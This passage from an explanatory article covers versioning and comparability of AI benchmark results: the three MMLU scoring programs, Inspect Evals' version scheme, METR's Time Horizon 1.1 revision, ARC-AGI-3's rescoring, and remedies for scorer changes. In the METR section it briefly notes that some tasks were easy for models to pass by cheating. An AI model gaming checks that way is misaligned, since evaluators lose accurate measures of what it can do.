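| Scorer code | The hidden tests now include refunds | Yes, if the evaluator kept the repaired program |
| Task data | The author corrects a wrong total in correct_totals.csv | No, because the model worked from the wrong total |
| Prompts | The instructions now mention cause.txt | No, because the model might have acted differently |
| Grader model and its instructions | The provider puts a new model behind the same name | Yes, if the evaluator kept the explanation |
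| Time and token limits | The model gets an hour instead of 30 minutes | No, because the model might have used the extra time |
| Environment image (a stored copy of the container's software) | A new Python version breaks one of the shop's tests | Only if the change didn't affect the model's work |
| Analysis code | Refusals no longer count in the average | Yes, the verdicts and their reasons are enough |

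The evaluator should record the commit of the scoring code, which identifies one exact state of its files. If a model does the grading, the evaluator should also record the model's dated snapshot, since a general name may point to whatever version the provider currently offers.

It is easy to forget to version analysis code. For example, METR logged a correction in March 2026 but kept the name Time Horizon 1.1, so a figure copied in February can differ from a current one with the same label.

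An evaluator can also have a program compute a short code from all seven records, as PyRIT does for its graders. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) identifies each version of a game by such a code. The game vc33, for example, went from 9851e02b to 5430563c in April. A different code shows that two versions differ, but a person still has to judge whether the difference could alter the results. If the program computes the code from the files, correcting a typo in a comment changes the code just as a new scoring rule does.

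### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced them. MMLU is a test of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, with four possible answers per question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the discrepancy to three programs that score the same questions in different ways.

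The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next word. It ignores all other words, so a model can get the point even if it would have written "Zygote". Stanford's program, HELM, scores what the model would write, so "Zygote" is a wrong answer. The leaderboard used LM Evaluation Harness, which at the time compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly. For instance, LM Evaluation Harness left out the opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the answers.

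Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same eight models. These are four of them.

| Model | Original program | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Compared with the other two programs, LM Evaluation Harness moved Falcon-40B from third place to first, lowered the strongest model's score by 15 points and raised the weakest one's by 7. This reduced the gap between the strongest and weakest models from 37 points to less than 16. Random guessing scores 25%, so GPT-NeoX's scores suggested some knowledge of the subjects on one program and almost none on the other two. Hugging Face points out that somebody who had perfectly reproduced LLaMA-65B and got 48.8% would have wrongly concluded that the training had failed.

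Hugging Face could not have fixed this using stored results from LM Evaluation Harness, because the total probability of a complete answer doesn't give the probability of its letter alone, and the harness had also used a different prompt. Volunteers changed LM Evaluation Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that the paper on Google's Gemini reported an MMLU score of 71.8%, while outside researchers measured 65.22%, both with five worked examples in the prompt. Stanford CRFM blames developers who publish too little about their prompts and don't use open evaluation software. It argues that results from the same open software are directly comparable, but the Hugging Face case shows that the software's version has to match too, because the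 2023 update to LM Evaluation Harness changed what its MMLU score meant.

### The version numbers of Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 evaluations for UK AISI's Inspect software. The collection's *Task Versioning* requires each evaluation to have a version made of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number, called the comparability version, rises whenever a change could alter the same model's results. The letter concerns only how people start the evaluation.

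| Part | When it rises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The same model could get a different result | A new scoring rule, a bug fix that affects results, other data, a reworded prompt, a different time limit |
| Letter | A command written for one version may not work with the other | Renaming the option max_toks to max_tokens, adding an option to shuffle the questions |

A new evaluation starts at version 1-A. The number and letter advance independently and never go back, so a change in scoring turns 1-C into 2-C, not 2-A. Results whose versions differ only in the letter are still comparable.

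Each new version needs an entry in the evaluation's changelog, a dated list of changes. Related evaluations share one changelog and get new versions together, so an evaluation's version number may rise because a related one changed. A reader has to check the entry to see which evaluation changed.

Published scores should quote the evaluation's own version, which Inspect stores in the log of each run, rather than the version of the whole software package. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the package version has three parts, and correcting a scorer raises only the last one, as any other bug fix does. A change from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 would look trivial even if it changed every score on one benchmark. Removing an evaluation raises the first part, although it has no effect on the other evaluations.

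Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains the scheme with MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A, from 19 February 2026, left out a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit per attempt to six minutes and let users configure processors and memory. The number changed from 3 to 4 because a model with more time may submit better work, and the letter changed from A to B because of the new configuration options.

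In the guide's example, someone tests GPT-4o on version 3 of the software, updates to version 4 and tests GPT-5. The guide then adds the two missing measurements, GPT-4o on version 4 and GPT-5 on version 3.

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5 | 0.940 | 0.955 |

The scores are illustrative, so they aren't evidence about either model or the effect of the time limit, but they show how the mistake arises. Comparing GPT-4o on version 3 with GPT-5 on version 4 gives a difference of 4.6 percentage points. Comparing them on the same version gives 3.1 or 3.5 points, depending on which version is used. All three differences are within the range the guide attributes to chance, because the standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points.

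The comparability version warns readers that results may differ, but doesn't tell them by how much. It also can't register a change outside the code, such as a provider replacing the model behind a grader's name. The changelog entry can fill the first gap if the evaluator measures the effect. For the invoice task, an entry could read:

> 3-A, 12 June. The hidden tests now include refunds. We ran the new tests on all 400 stored programs, and 11 passes became fails, five of them from the same model. All published scores now use version 3.

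### Four ways to deal with a change

The remedy that takes the least work is to re-score the stored attempts with the new scorer. The tested models don't have to attempt the tasks again, so re-scoring takes only some computing time or one call to a model grader per attempt. The evaluator should first run the old scorer again on those attempts. If it no longer returns the old verdicts, something besides the scorer has changed, and the evaluator has to find out what before trusting the new verdicts.

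Evaluators can re-score an old attempt only if they kept whatever the new scorer examines. If only the transcript of an invoice attempt is left, the tests for refunds can't run because the program is gone. Re-scoring also fails if the change to the evaluation would have affected what the model did. For example, an attempt made under a 30-minute limit doesn't show what the model would have achieved in an hour. Evaluators who saved intermediate states can score what existed after 30 minutes of an hour-long attempt, but that score is unreliable if the model knew it had an hour and planned accordingly.

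Re-running means having the old models make new attempts under the new version, which Inspect Evals calls backfilling. It works for changes to prompts, limits and tasks, but can be expensive. A single METR evaluation takes about 1,000 attempts, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on ARC Prize's benchmark of interactive games, puts the cost of testing a leading reasoning model at tens of thousands of dollars.

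The old models also have to be available, and providers regularly withdraw them. METR prepared for this by running o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on its new tasks before their provider withdrew them. Re-running has another weakness if the agents can use the internet, because an old model may find solutions published after its first attempts.

The evaluator can instead freeze the old version and run new models on it. This takes the least work when there are many old models and only one new one. However, every known fault stays in the measurement, and the old version has to keep working. For example, freezing MLE-Bench just before version 3-A would have required a competition that was no longer available. Freezing is therefore most useful for finishing a comparison that is already under way.

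Finally, the evaluator can start a new series and leave the old scores as they are. This requires no extra attempts, but readers can no longer compare new models with old ones. Running a few models on both versions shows how much the change affects scores. If all of them gain about 5 points, readers can roughly adjust the other models' scores, but if one gains 15 and another loses 5, no single adjustment will work.

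### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced the tasks behind its time horizons and moved its evaluations to new software at the same time. It calls the old version Time Horizon 1.0 and the new one Time Horizon 1.1.

METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks, changed 53 and left 102 as they were. It also added 73 tasks, which brought the total to 228. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long people take, and 13 got both. Most of the changed and removed tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy for models to pass by cheating, or had faulty scorers.

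The main benefit was more evidence about long tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a time horizon. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, and some models had been so far behind the best when they came out that they would hardly have affected the trend. The estimates moved in both directions. (These are the January figures, from before the March correction.)

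| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |

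The later GPT-4 seemed clearly better than the earlier one on the old tasks, but the two are almost equal on the new tasks. The time horizons of the 19 remaining models changed by between −57% and +55%, so no single factor would convert their old values to the new ones.

Because older models moved down and newer ones up, the trend became steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, 1.0 | Doubling time, 1.1 |
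|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the weakest comparison because METR had no new estimates for pre-2023 models and used the old ones in both columns. Nobody knows whether those models would also have done worse on the new tasks. In the second row, the two columns use overlapping but different sets of models.

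The new doubling time of 131 days is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this doesn't mean the difference is due to chance. The interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and therefore measure a slightly different trend, because it lacks strict criteria for selecting tasks. Together, the new task set and the smaller set of models shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than any change to the human completion times did in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

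Readers can easily mistake such a revision for news about AI. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant news in the update, and said time horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But the acceleration was already in the old data, where the doubling time of 109 days since 2024 also amounts to growth of about tenfold a year. News reports also mix up the versions. Newsroom America attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, but METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months.

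### METR's test of the new software

METR also switched the software that runs the attempts from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect. To separate the effect of this switch from the effect of the new tasks, it ran several models with both programs. For three of these models, it published results for all four combinations of task set and software.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
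|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised o3's time horizon with both the old and the new software. Changing the software lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. METR concludes that the software change accounts for a relatively small share of the overall changes.

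That is fair for most models, but the software had some effect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, probably because Vivaria's harness suited them slightly better. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, ran only on the old tasks. Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, and Opus 4.5 went from 289 to 270. Both differences are well within the confidence intervals, but a reader who saw only the 34% rise for Sonnet 4.5 could have mistaken it for an improvement in the model.

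This test is a good model for other evaluators because it can separate the effects of two changes made together. When Anthropic changed both the scoring and the scaffold on CORE-Bench, the published results couldn't be used to tell the two effects apart. METR still offers both versions on its website and has published the data for both, so anyone can check how much a conclusion depends on the version. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again, so readers should check that two figures come from the same version before drawing a trend line through them.

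### The revised ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model needs in a game with the number people needed on their first try. On 14 April 2026, less than a month after launching the benchmark, ARC Prize changed the scoring formula. The scores for the four models it had tested at launch changed too.

| Model | March version of the paper | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
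| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 doubled its score and moved from third place to first. All scores were below 1% in both versions, so the broader conclusion that these models could hardly play the games didn't change.

A model's score on an ARC-AGI-3 level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. In March, the human action count came from the second-best person on that level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. ARC Prize therefore replaced the second-best person's count with the median.

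Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 15 and 20 actions, and a model takes 28. The model's score rises from (10/28)², or about 13%, under the old rule to (14/28)², or 25%, under the new one, even though the model did the same thing.

The second change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so strong levels can make up for a weak one. Under the old rule, a player could be much faster than the human baseline on every level but one and still get less than 100% for the game. The total for a game still can't exceed 100%.

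The text of *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115% as the maximum score for a level. But the paper's formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 132%. Readers need the code to know which limit applies. The difference doesn't affect models that are much slower than people, but it could matter once models are faster than people.

The two announced changes also can't fully explain the new scores. The median person never needs fewer actions than the second-best person, and a higher maximum can't lower a score. Re-scoring the same attempts therefore couldn't have lowered any score, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the attempts or the games. On the same day, ARC Prize released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games, though the leaderboard uses a different set of 55 games. ARC Prize reports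 a net increase of 0.5 percentage points for people and AI, which doesn't match any of the four changes in the table.

ARC Prize had good reasons for the new rule, and mid-April was an easy time to introduce it because only a few models had scores. But it should have published scores for the old attempts under both rules, so that readers could see how much of the doubling for Claude Opus 4.6 came from the change in formula.

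Three months later, a change to the harness had a much larger effect. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but the comparison is informative because both runs used the same games and scoring rule.

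Rescoring the first run could not have produced the second result, because the model played differently when it could remember its plans. Neither result should be compared with the model's official score of 7.8%, because both come from the easier public games, which ARC Prize doesn't use for its leaderboard. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses under separate names, which is the right solution when both settings are reasonable.

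### Keeping a flawed scorer or correcting it

One can reasonably argue for leaving a flawed scorer alone. If its error rates are the same for every model, the models stay in the right order and a trend over several years is still visible. Every correction permanently drops some old models from the comparison, as METR's did. Corrections can also be unfair, because a developer that studies its own model's failures will mostly report faults that lowered its score.

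Scorer errors rarely affect all models equally. On the corrected airline tasks of τ-bench, GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Errors like those in the old version of FrontierMath can also make progress seem to slow down when models have simply solved all the problems that are sound. And a buyer who wants to know how often a model succeeds needs a correct figure now, even if it can't be compared with earlier scores.

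Correcting the scorer is therefore usually better, provided that the evaluator keeps the old scores available under their own version. If people use the benchmark only to compare models, keeping the flawed scorer is defensible when its faults are small and affect all the models about equally. An evaluator can check this by scoring a sample of stored attempts from several models with both versions. The correction can wait if it adds between 1 and 2 points to each model's score, but not if it changes the models' order.

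Maintainers can keep more results comparable by releasing corrections together, perhaps twice a year. MLE-Bench's comparability version changed twice within a week, so results from the days between those changes can be compared with very few others. Maintainers can often leave a slightly wrong tolerance on one task until the next release, but they should immediately fix an error that lets empty answers pass.

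The right remedy depends mainly on what changed and what the evaluator has kept.

| Situation | What to do | Comparability version |
|---|---|---|
| Only documentation or the names of options changed | Keep all scores | Stays the same |
| The averaging or other analysis changed | Recalculate every model's result from the stored verdicts | Rises |
| The tests, reference answers or grader changed, and the final states and answers are stored | Re-score all attempts of all models | Rises |
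| The tests, reference answers or grader changed, but the final states or answers are missing | Re-run the models that are still available and show the others under the old version | Rises |
| The instructions, task data, limits or harness changed | Re-run at least the models in the current comparison | Rises |
| A small fault turns up in the middle of a comparison | Finish with the frozen version, describe the fault and correct it afterwards | Rises with the correction |
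| Much of the task set changed, or many old models are gone | Start a new series and run several models on both versions | Rises, with a new name for the series |
| Nobody knows whether a change affects results | Run one weak and one strong model on both versions | Rises unless the results show no meaningful difference |
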